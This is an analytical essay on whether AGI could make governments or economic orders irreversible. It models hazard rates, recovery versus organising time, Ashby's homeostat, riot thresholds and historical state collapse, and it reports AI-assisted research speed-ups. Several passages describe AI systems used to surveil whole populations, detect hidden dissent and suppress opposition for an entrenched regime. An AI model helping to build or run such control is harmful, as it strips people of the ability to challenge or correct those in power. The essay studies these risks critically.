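# Could AGI Lock In Economic and Political Systems Irreversibly?

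## What does it mean for a system to be locked in?

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean that an important feature of a society, such as who governs or who owns what, has become very unlikely to change. Several argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lock in a government or an economic order. Past rulers who wanted permanence failed because they died, their own soldiers turned on them, or a stronger neighbour invaded, and AGI, on this argument, could remove most of these causes of failure. One version adds that an institution run by self-improving AI would repair any disruption before its opponents could organise to exploit it. That version is pieced together from several texts, and no single author sets it out in full.

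In a hypothetical state, AI systems collect taxes, direct the police, route food and fuel, issue permits and pay pensions. Fifty thousand people stop paying tax in protest. The tax system detects the shortfall the same day, starts deducting what they owe from their bank accounts, and then rewrites the rule that had let them withhold payment. When protesters block a fuel depot, the supply system reroutes deliveries and then spreads its reserves over more depots so that the next blockade achieves less. No inspector or police officer has to agree to any of this. An institution's AI layer is the set of AI systems through which it monitors, decides, acts and revises its own procedures. In this state, the AI layer does nearly all the work of government.

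*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which makes the fullest case that lock-in is feasible, defines AGI as AI that can do every task, including physical ones, at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The cost condition matters because a government that could automate its police only at ten times the wage bill would probably keep hiring officers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) borrows a lower standard, requiring performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI that met only this lower standard could run a finance ministry and still need people to drive the fuel lorries, so the stricter definition is the right one for claims about whole institutions.

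Finnveden and colleagues have roughly human-level AI in mind, and they don't think their argument needs superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They also allow that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. They don't claim that very stable institutions become possible as soon as AGI arrives, because the features that make AI stable may take longer to develop.

### Three accounts of lock-in

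In The Precipice (2020), his book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change" (quoted in Finnveden et al.). He also sorts permanent dystopias by who wants them: a world that nobody wants but that people cannot coordinate to leave, a world that a small group forces on everyone else, and a world that people mistakenly want.

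That last case shows the difficulty with a test of what people can change. If everybody wants the world they have, they could perhaps leave it tomorrow, but they won't. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition for a related reason: applying it requires deciding which entities count and what options each of them has, which is hard when somebody has built some of those entities to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI administrator might have full legal power to amend a constitution and a built-in aversion to amending it. Change is easy if the administrator counts as someone who could make it, and almost impossible if the administrator counts as part of the system, even though the constitution is equally likely to be amended in both cases.

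The philosopher William MacAskill reaches the same conclusion by considering human rulers. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), his essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes powerful people who shape society in a certain way and continue to do so indefinitely. They could change their minds at any time, so the society still has a way out, but he thinks such cases are among the central ones that the word "lock-in" should cover.

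Finnveden and colleagues therefore define lock-in by probability instead of ability. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time, and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Suppose ten forms of government each have a 10% chance of prevailing a million years from now. Then one alliance wins a war, after which two of the ten have a 45% chance each and the other eight share the remaining 10%. The victory would be a lock-in event, even though nobody could yet tell which of the two will prevail.

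Finnveden and colleagues intend the probabilities here to be the forecasts of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one. Only things like the weather, or the DNA of people not yet born, would still count as chance for this observer. We can be unsure what the observer would predict, so it makes sense to give a 50% chance that some institution is very stable.

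Under this definition, lock-in does not have to be a regime, or even bad. Human extinction counts, and so would a wave of space settlement in which groups set off in different directions and permanently lose the ability to coordinate. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They acknowledge as a weakness that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

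MacAskill calls theirs the best definition of lock-in he knows, but still finds the term awkward. "Notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which covers any effect that could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be.

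MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence that does what its designers intended. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, so no particular state of affairs would persist, but which country had won could still matter. He measures path dependence by the fall in the variance of the value of the future. He expects a fall of about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI, though this estimate is a personal judgement and isn't based on a model.

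"Irreversible" is more useful if it means that nobody undoes an arrangement over some stated period, rather than that escape is impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a stable global totalitarian regime could deprive humanity of most of the future's expected value even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. Any claim of irreversibility also has to name the people who are unable to undo the arrangement. If a dictator could repeal a tax code with a signature but his subjects cannot touch it for fifty years, the code is irreversible for them over that period but reversible for him. Ord's question about ability still applies, because it matters a great deal to the subjects whether persuading one man would be enough.

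### What could be locked in, and for how long

The fixed feature might be a ruler. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The fixed feature might instead be a constitution. In MacAskill's sketch, a dominant power builds an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it authority over military and police robots. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check the systems that have gone on learning. Whether those systems would stay loyal is a separate question. Ownership could also become fixed, for instance if the first groups to settle other star systems could defend them forever with few resources.

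MacAskill cares most about values, which could outlast any person or regime. They could also persist without a dictator, for example if each generation can choose the preferences of the next.

A political system can be locked in while the economic system stays open. Suppose an AGI enforces only the rule that free elections take place every four years and the losers leave office. Voters could nationalise the railways in one decade and sell them in the next, but they could not elect a party that abolishes elections. The political procedure would stay fixed for as long as the AGI worked as intended. Finnveden and colleagues describe such an institution as stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection, and they think it plausible that this would be a good thing.

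Discussions of lock-in cover periods from decades to trillions of years. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that it could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long without economic growth or new technology. Over billions of years, it would have to leave the planet and might encounter aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they treat 20% as a rough lower bound on the probability that this is feasible. These claims are about whether such a society could be built, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone would build one.

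A regime needs a very low yearly risk of overthrow to have a good chance of lasting for the longer periods. With a 1% risk every year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need an average yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

MacAskill replies, in effect, that leaders don't have to reach such a figure at the outset. If they are very likely to keep power for 10 years, they can use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen rounds of doubling add up to more than a million years, and if each round has a 90% chance of success, the regime has about a one in six chance of getting through all of them. With a constant 1% yearly risk, its chance of lasting that long would be vastly lower. But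 the regime would still fail eventually unless its odds kept improving from one round to the next, so being "very likely" to succeed in each round is not quite enough for permanent lock-in.

Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, and add that a group need not decide at the start what to lock in. It could first make society stable in general, then settle on particular values over several hundred years. In that case, there might be no identifiable moment of lock-in.

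### How far AI has got

As of December 2026, nobody has built AGI in the strict sense, and no state runs on an AI layer like the one described above. But companies do have AI that helps them make better AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, the company's own figure, reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

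Better evidence came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor.) Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that overall the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own estimate in September, in the system card (the safety documentation) for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, was a speed-up of at least 1.5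 times.

It is harder to establish how much of this is due to AI. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that METR's best guess is about 80%, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic has since told investors, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

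People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assistance, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous AI work will soon contribute more. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that no AI system can yet produce the next generation of AI by itself, though one might soon.

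Even an AI system that could do this would be improving AI models, which researchers can score against a benchmark within days. The self-optimising layer in the imagined state does not yet exist, and it would have to improve tax rules and police deployments, for which nobody has a comparable test.

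## How could an institution recover faster than its opponents can organise?

Suppose somebody built such a layer and it worked. When protesters block a fuel depot in the imagined state, the institution's recovery time is how long it takes to regain working control. The protesters' organising time is how long they take to turn the blockade into a challenge that could succeed. If the lorries are running again by evening, and the protesters need three weeks to bring in the dockers and railway workers, the blockade fails however popular it is.

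### The argument in five steps

The claim that an AI-run institution would always win this race has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI layer detects disruptions early, often while people are still planning them.
2. It decides what to do and carries out repairs at machine speed.
3. It learns from each challenge, so the same weakness rarely works twice.
4. Opponents still need human time to find each other, build trust, agree on a plan and act.
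5. So no disruption stays open long enough for opponents to use it.

The support for these steps comes from essays that are mostly about something else, and it is uneven.

The first premise has the most support. *AGI and Lock-in* considers a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic superiority, has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, and aims to keep its power. Such an institution could assign one AI to watch each potential opponent, although Finnveden and colleagues think this is much more than it would need. They expect it to catch nearly every treacherous act, and think a serious plot probably requires many such acts in sequence. If each step independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, a twenty-step plot has a 12% chance of staying secret. At 50% per step, that chance falls to about one in a million.

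Watching everybody this closely would have been absurdly expensive in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues give a price of about $10 an hour to rent hardware that probably matches or exceeds the processing power of a human brain, which comes to roughly $88,000 a year for each person watched. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past. At those rates, the yearly bill ten years later would be somewhere between $300 and $15,000 per person. (They note that the current kind of chip is approaching its physical limits, so the past rate might not continue.)

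In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes detection at an earlier stage. He thinks a powerful AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". He wants governments to prevent this, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. MacAskill's essay for Forethought adds that advanced AI would forecast further ahead, so leaders would be less likely to lose their influence through a mistake.

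The texts support the second premise by appealing to AGI's speed and the institution's redundancy. Finnveden and colleagues point out that transistors can send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons, so AGI could do cognitive work much faster than people. They also describe an institution that keeps copies of its information, AI systems and essential resources all over the Earth, so that no local disaster could stop it from rebuilding. But they never say how long rebuilding would take. The AI systems could plausibly restore a corrupted tax database from a copy within minutes, but repairing a burnt-out electrical substation would also depend on how quickly robots could reach it and whether replacement parts had already been manufactured.

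The third premise comes from a single remark in the same work, that every time the institution noticed a mistake, the system could adapt to make such mistakes less likely. This only works for mistakes the institution notices, so it can't learn from a weakness that its opponents have found and are saving for later. But Finnveden and colleagues suggest simulating crises to test whether AI systems stay loyal, and an institution could presumably rehearse its repairs the same way, without waiting for real trouble.

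The fourth premise has the least support. Amodei comes closest when he says that populations would find it very hard to overthrow an AI-enabled autocracy because they wouldn't have powerful AI of their own. He is comparing the two sides' strength, though, and doesn't estimate how long an opposition would need to organise. If opponents do have AI that can plan and negotiate for them, they too will organise faster.

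Opponents can also organise before a disruption starts. The members of a movement that has met every week for six years already trust each other and have a plan, so when the fuel runs out they may need only a few hours to act. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the first, because the AI layer has to find and break up standing organisations before any disruption happens. If it can't, repairing the depot by evening might be too slow.

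The case in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on the institution recovering faster than its opponents can organise. A dominant institution whose loyal AI systems far outnumber its opponents could let them organise for a year and still defeat them. Speed matters more for an institution that would lose to a well-organised opposition and so has to prevent one from forming. A government with strong rivals abroad or a divided economy at home might be in that position.

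The argument also moves from premises about what usually happens to a conclusion about every disruption. An institution that recovers in time from 99 disruptions out of 100 satisfies the first four steps on any ordinary reading, but the hundredth could still bring it down.

### Ashby's self-adjusting machine

The third premise has a precursor in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, an electromagnetic machine with four units that could be coupled in different ways (Di Paolo, 2006, lecture slides). When an experimenter disturbed it enough to move a critical variable away from its proper value, the machine changed its own structure in steps, stopping only when its new behaviour kept the variable within limits (Principia Cybernetica Web, *Homeostat*).

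Ashby called this property ultrastability, and *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) made it the central principle of a theory of how brains learn. One of his examples is a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. The kitten might spit at the fire, dab at it or walk almost into it, but with experience it settles at a distance where it is neither burnt nor cold.

A thermostat shows the difference between ordinary stability and ultrastability. It switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. If somebody crosses the wires so that the heater comes on when the room is already hot, an ordinary thermostat will keep making the room hotter. An ultrastable one would react to the extreme temperature by repeatedly changing its own wiring until the temperature came back into range.

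Such a system has a fast feedback loop that adjusts the heater and a slower one that adjusts the fast loop. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), which applies Ashby's idea to computer memory, describes the slow loop as acting only when the fast loop fails to keep an essential variable within viable bounds. Once the system finds an arrangement that works, it keeps it even after the original disturbance has gone. In Di Paolo's terms, a regulator that could handle one type of disturbance has reorganised itself to handle a second, so we can say it has learned.

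In the imagined state, the fast loop sends lorries around the blocked depot, and the slow loop changes the rule about where to store fuel. The essential variables might be fuel stocks, tax revenue and the number of working police robots. "Self-optimising" describes much the same arrangement, but an AI layer would search differently from Ashby's machine. *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks* (2014) describes how an ultrastable system changes its settings at random until it escapes the critical condition. Suppose a government had twenty rules, each either on or off, and only one combination worked. There are about a million combinations, so trying a random one each day would take about 2,900 years on average. If the AI layer could work out separately whether each rule was right, it would need at most twenty trials.

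Ashby wrote in his preface that three chapters show his principle to be inadequate in systems without "part-functions", variables that stay constant for long stretches and so divide a system into pieces that can adapt separately. Governments are probably only partly divided in this way. A state can change its fuel storage without touching its pension rules, but a change to taxes affects nearly everything.

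The search isn't guaranteed to succeed, either. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) says only that a system outside its viable limits "has a chance" of finding settings that bring it back. Because the homeostat reorganised itself only after something had gone wrong, it had to survive each new kind of disturbance once before it could adapt to it. Acting faster doesn't always help. Ashby remarks that a car set in motion without a driver will probably destroy itself sooner than one left standing.

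Ultrastability also provides only limited lock-in, because the system protects its essential variables by changing everything else, including its own rules. If a government's AI layer has to keep revenue and fuel stocks within bounds and may alter any law to do so, the government might last a very long time while its constitution disappears. To lock in the constitution, the AI layer's builders would have to add it to the variables that the slow loop protects, which would leave the AI layer with fewer ways to respond to trouble.

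### An illustrative model

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a system which has lasted until now falls. If we count only the kind of fall that the argument is about, we can write it as:

hazard rate = disruptions per year × chance that recovery time exceeds organising time

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured these quantities for a government run by AI. Suppose a state has two serious disruptions a year, and each has a 1% chance of lasting long enough for opponents to use it. Its hazard rate is then 2% a year. If that rate never changes, the state will last 50 years on average and has a 14% chance of lasting a century.

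Suppose an AI layer makes the 1% chance a hundred times smaller. The state's average life rises to 5,000 years. It has a 98% chance of lasting a century and an 82% chance of lasting a thousand years, which would make it irreversible for anyone alive at the start and for their grandchildren. But it isn't permanent, since its chance of lasting 50,000 years is about one in 22,000.

Whether faster AI could achieve a hundredfold cut depends on where the 1% came from. The argument works best if every repair takes the same time and opponents occasionally organise much faster than usual. Suppose every repair takes a day, and opponents need 100 days on average but are equally likely to succeed on any given day. They will finish within the first day about 1% of the time, so cutting the repair to a quarter of an hour would cut that chance about a hundredfold. The real chance might fall to almost nothing,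 because opponents could not organise a revolution that quickly.

But the 1% could have a different source. Suppose 99 disruptions out of 100 are software faults that the AI layer fixes in a minute, while the hundredth destroys equipment that takes six months to replace, which is long enough for opponents to organise. The chance is again 1%. Making the software repairs a thousand times faster would not reduce it, because those repairs already finish before opponents can organise. The hazard depends on how often the slowest repairs overlap with the fastest organising, so we can learn very little about it from the typical recovery time. AI's advantage in thinking speed helps least with slow physical repairs.

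AI might also increase the number of disruptions. Finnveden and colleagues argue that faster thinking would speed up the social processes and technological progress that mostly drive wars and major shifts in power, so people could live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. They give this as a reason leaders would want more stability. In the model, though, a rise from two disruptions a year to two hundred would exactly cancel the hundredfold improvement and return the hazard to 2%.

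The model leaves out some threats to the institution. It assumes that disruptions arrive one at a time, but opponents could cause ten on the same day and overwhelm the repair crews. It also excludes every cause of collapse other than domestic disruptions. If foreign invasion adds a constant risk of 0.5% a year, cutting the domestic risk to 0.02% leaves a total of 0.52%, and the institution lasts about 190 years on average instead of 5,000.

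### What permanence would take

A system with a constant hazard rate, however low, has no chance of lasting forever. For a system to have any chance, its hazard must keep declining fast enough that the yearly hazards over all future time add up to a finite total. The chance of lasting forever is then e (about 2.718) raised to minus that total.

If the state's 2% annual hazard falls smoothly, halving every decade, the total over all time is about 0.29, which gives a 75% chance that nobody ever overturns it. More than half of the risk of being overturned comes in the first ten years. If the hazard takes fifty years to halve, the chance of never falling is only 24%, and if it takes a century, the chance is 6%. So an institution that learns quickly at the start is much more likely to survive than one that learns slowly, even if both learn without limit.

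This puts a number on what the third premise requires. With two disruptions a year, the state goes through twenty in a decade. For its hazard to halve in that time, each disruption it survives has to make the next one about 3.4% less likely to succeed. That seems a small improvement for a system that can rewrite its own rules, but it has to continue forever and apply to every kind of threat. Even if twenty blockades taught an AI layer nearly everything about blockades, it might have learned nothing about a kind of crisis that comes once in ten thousand years.

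If even a small part of the hazard never shrinks, the system eventually falls. With a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year added to the example above, the system still has a 68% chance of lasting a thousand years, but about a one in 29,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years.

The same condition applies to the "lock-in escape velocity" in MacAskill's essay for Forethought, where leaders use each secure period to prepare one twice as long. If they have a 90% chance of getting through each period, their yearly risk halves each time but lasts twice as long, so the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. If the chance of losing power in a period instead halves each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), they have an 81% chance of never losing it.

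| How the hazard behaves | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years | Never falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 2% a year | 14% | about 1 in 500 million | practically zero | zero |
| Constant 0.02% a year | 98% | 82% | practically zero | zero |
| Starts at 2%, halves every decade | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The same, plus a constant 0.01% | 74% | 68% | practically zero | zero |
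| Periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on, with a 90% chance of surviving each | 70% | 50% | 18% | zero |

In both MacAskill's idea and the model, a regime doesn't have to be very secure at first if it improves quickly, and it is most at risk in its early years. In the argument about speed, the improvement comes from the AI layer dealing with disruptions, whereas in MacAskill's idea it comes from leaders deliberately using their time in power to find ways to keep power, which could include any method.

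MacAskill argues that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in, and he thinks it is probably possible to reach escape velocity already. He suggests that the American Founding Fathers might have done it. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive and spread for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and uses AGI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the very long-term future roughly as they wished. The example also shows how much luck each step might involve, since nobody in 1787 could have planned for AGI-enforced institutions.

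One reason to expect the hazard to keep falling is what MacAskill calls technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it could. No new invention could then upset the existing order. But the institution would also have no new ways of protecting itself left to discover, so any remaining risk might never go away, and over a long enough period it would end the institution.

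For most purposes this may not matter much. If the 2% hazard halves every decade for a century and then stops falling, it reaches about one in 51,000 a year. Such a state would probably fall one day, but people living under it could expect it to last roughly ten times as long as recorded history. The difference between that and permanence is of no practical use to a dissident, though it matters to someone comparing possible futures over millions of years.

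### What the published estimates measure

Several writers have given numerical estimates for lock-in, or for something close to it, but none has estimated how often an AI-run institution would recover before its opponents could organise.

Finnveden and colleagues' figures for a trillion-year society (more likely than not, with 20% as a rough lower bound) concern whether it is feasible. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they consider the claims about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are somewhat less sure that AI systems would keep the right goals for that long. Although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift, so they can't show that the hazard in the model has no floor.

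Finnveden and colleagues argue briefly that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, for example, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. Ashby reasoned similarly about the nervous system, where whatever is unstable tends to destroy itself and be replaced by what is stable. The reasoning is sound if there are states that a society can enter and never leave. If the chance of leaving a state never falls below some minimum above zero, societies will spend most of their time in the more stable states but will still leave them eventually. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that getting different groups to agree would be a much larger obstacle to building a stable institution than the cost.

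MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This is an expected fall, so it doesn't necessarily mean a one-in-three chance of lock-in. The expected fall would be a third if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the value of the future completely, and otherwise they settle nothing. It would also be a third if events were certain to remove a third of the variance and leave the rest. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his own summary of the paper, he says he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will occur. He does think there is a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, begins within ten years. But an intelligence explosion is only one possible cause of lock-in, and many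 things would still have to happen afterwards for lock-in to result.

Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In 2021 he wrote an essay on lock-in as a weak point in that argument, which Finnveden and colleagues list among the earlier discussions of the subject. He was worried partly because he had treated the topic thinly, without a detailed technical report to support it. He also noted that a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and that better technology wouldn't obviously change this. He still thought lock-in was a real possibility, but gave no probability. Faster repairs at home might never remove the risk of foreign attack.

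The oldest of these estimates comes from the economist Bryan Caplan. In a post for Econlib (2008) that quoted his own book chapter, he gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. The figure, which he called a guess, combines the chance that such a government appears with the chance that it lasts, and it isn't specifically about AI. He was thinking partly of a world with no free countries for people to compare with their own, and partly of technologies that could improve surveillance or extend dictators' lives. He also worried that people might create a world government to protect humanity from other catastrophes, and that it would then turn totalitarian.

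80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports the figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, and puts the true risk much lower. But lasting a thousand years is far easier than lasting forever. A regime with a constant chance of about one in 1,440 of ending each year would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, but would almost certainly be gone within 20,000.

Caplan's estimate also depends on how he reads the past. In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), he said that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich survived for less than thirteen years. Caplan wrote that the "deep question" was whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or had been unlucky.

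## What has brought governments and economic systems down in the past?

*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers Caplan's question. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilised states: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They acknowledge that these overlap and that there may be others. They argue that each depended on conditions that might not hold in future, so the short lives of past regimes are not strong evidence that a stable regime is impossible.

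### Four sources of instability

Some states have fallen to foreign invasion. Spanish conquistadors and their native allies ended the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without attacking it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues also cite Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier.

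A world government would face no foreign threats, but *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the argument therefore needs something close to world peace. He thinks it utopian to expect the great powers to choose peace under the stress of climate change. This makes lock-in less likely, but not infeasible. Schliesser also thinks values stay more varied where no empire rules. He points out that the Hundred Schools of Thought, the period of Chinese philosophy that MacAskill uses to illustrate a society still open to many values, coincided with the Warring States period.

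How much ageing matters depends on what one measures. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, which describes his results as forthcoming. Both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator has a 7% chance each year of losing power to a rival and a 3% chance of dying. He would rule for 10 years on average, or about 14 if he couldn't die and about 33 if no rival could remove him. Soviet and Chinese leaders were harder to remove than most, so more depended on when they died.

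The same arithmetic suggests that ending death would help a secure regime much more than an insecure one. If the dictator had already cut the risk from rivals to 0.1% a year, immortality would extend his average rule from about 32 years to 1,000. Sandberg's figure of four years describes past dictators, so we can infer little from it about one who had already dealt with his rivals.

New technology has undermined old orders by changing which groups prosper and which ideas spread. Agriculture let larger groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues think such changes matter only when competing groups start out roughly equal. They find it implausible that an invention would let a powerless faction defeat a dominant institution. The Catholic Church had dominated religion in western Europe for centuries before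 the printing press, but it wasn't dominant in their sense because it had no army that could overrule the German princes who protected Martin Luther.

They divide internal rebellion into two kinds. In one, essential supporters such as the army launch a coup or allow one they could have stopped. In the other, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters oppose them throughout. Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI would eliminate the first kind, and a large enough gap in power between regime and population would make the second implausible.

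### How an uprising forms

Most people who would like to see a government fall won't be the first to confront its police. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, the share of the group he would have to see join a riot before he joined it himself. Rioting gets safer as the crowd grows, because each person is less likely to be arrested. Someone with a threshold of 0% will riot alone, while a cautious person might wait until 80% or 90% of the group has joined.

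In an example from Granovetter, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

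The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd F(1%) = 1%, so it stops at one person.

Crowds with a more natural mix of thresholds can be just as sensitive to small changes. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12.2, about six people riot, but if it is 12.3, nearly everybody does. No police force could measure a crowd that precisely, and it's hard to see how an AI system could either.

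Both examples assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes join too early, hold back too long or drop out. At one setting, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. With that setting, each of the two people with threshold 2 in the altered crowd has a 45% chance of joining at the next step after the first window breaks, so the gap is much less likely to stop the riot. In the simulations, a little randomness made outcomes more predictable, because they depended less on the exact mix of people and more on how strongly the group wanted to act. A group with too few people willing to go first could still start by accident, and these effects were stronger in larger groups. If real crowds behave like this, a government that relies on arresting ringleaders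 is less safe than Granovetter's first example suggests, at least where discontent is widespread.

Discontent is hard to see. The economist Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak, which he calls preference falsification. Their silence makes the government look more popular than it is, and this keeps others quiet too. When a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few people speak up, others follow, and a government that had looked secure can lose its support.

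Rebels are as badly informed as rulers about when a regime will fall. In a conversation published by Persuasion, Kuran recalls that Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution, only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917. Scholars also have trouble predicting which regimes will fall. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) listed the regimes in Belarus, Iran, Russia, Syria, Turkey and Venezuela as especially resilient to challenges from below, while warning that regimes often look immovable until they fall. Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 in an offensive that lasted less than two weeks.

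These models partly support the argument about speed and partly weaken it. Stopping a riot of six people is far easier than stopping one of sixty thousand, and an AI system would probably respond sooner than a ministry. But the government can't tell which small incidents will grow. It could respond to all of them, but harsh responses can bring more people out. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) recounts how the government of Bangladesh killed hundreds of protesters in July 2024, and how the outrage forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee the country in August.

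The surveillance Amodei describes could remove some of the surprise, because it would find much of the discontent that people hide in public. Thresholds would be harder to find, because they depend on what people would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet, which they may not know themselves.

### How often states fall and protests succeed

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) studied premodern states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. Its main database covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and a second, with 291 societies, produced similar results, according to Resilience. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying keeps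 doubling every six or seven years.

To reach MacAskill's "escape velocity", a regime needs its yearly risk of collapse to keep falling, but the risk for these states rose over their first two hundred years. The rise isn't certain, since Samuel Arbesman's earlier analysis of about forty ancient empires found a constant risk. But neither study found that states generally became safer with experience. This is surprising because fragile states drop out of the data early, which should make the survivors look safer even if no individual state improves. Some of the levelling-off may come from this effect.

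Timothy Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. If so, a regime would gain more from becoming less vulnerable to shocks than from suffering fewer of them. Scheffer's study left out states after 1800, partly because some still exist and partly because modern states behave so differently, as Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains. The study is therefore weak evidence about modern states, and even weaker evidence about a state with AGI.

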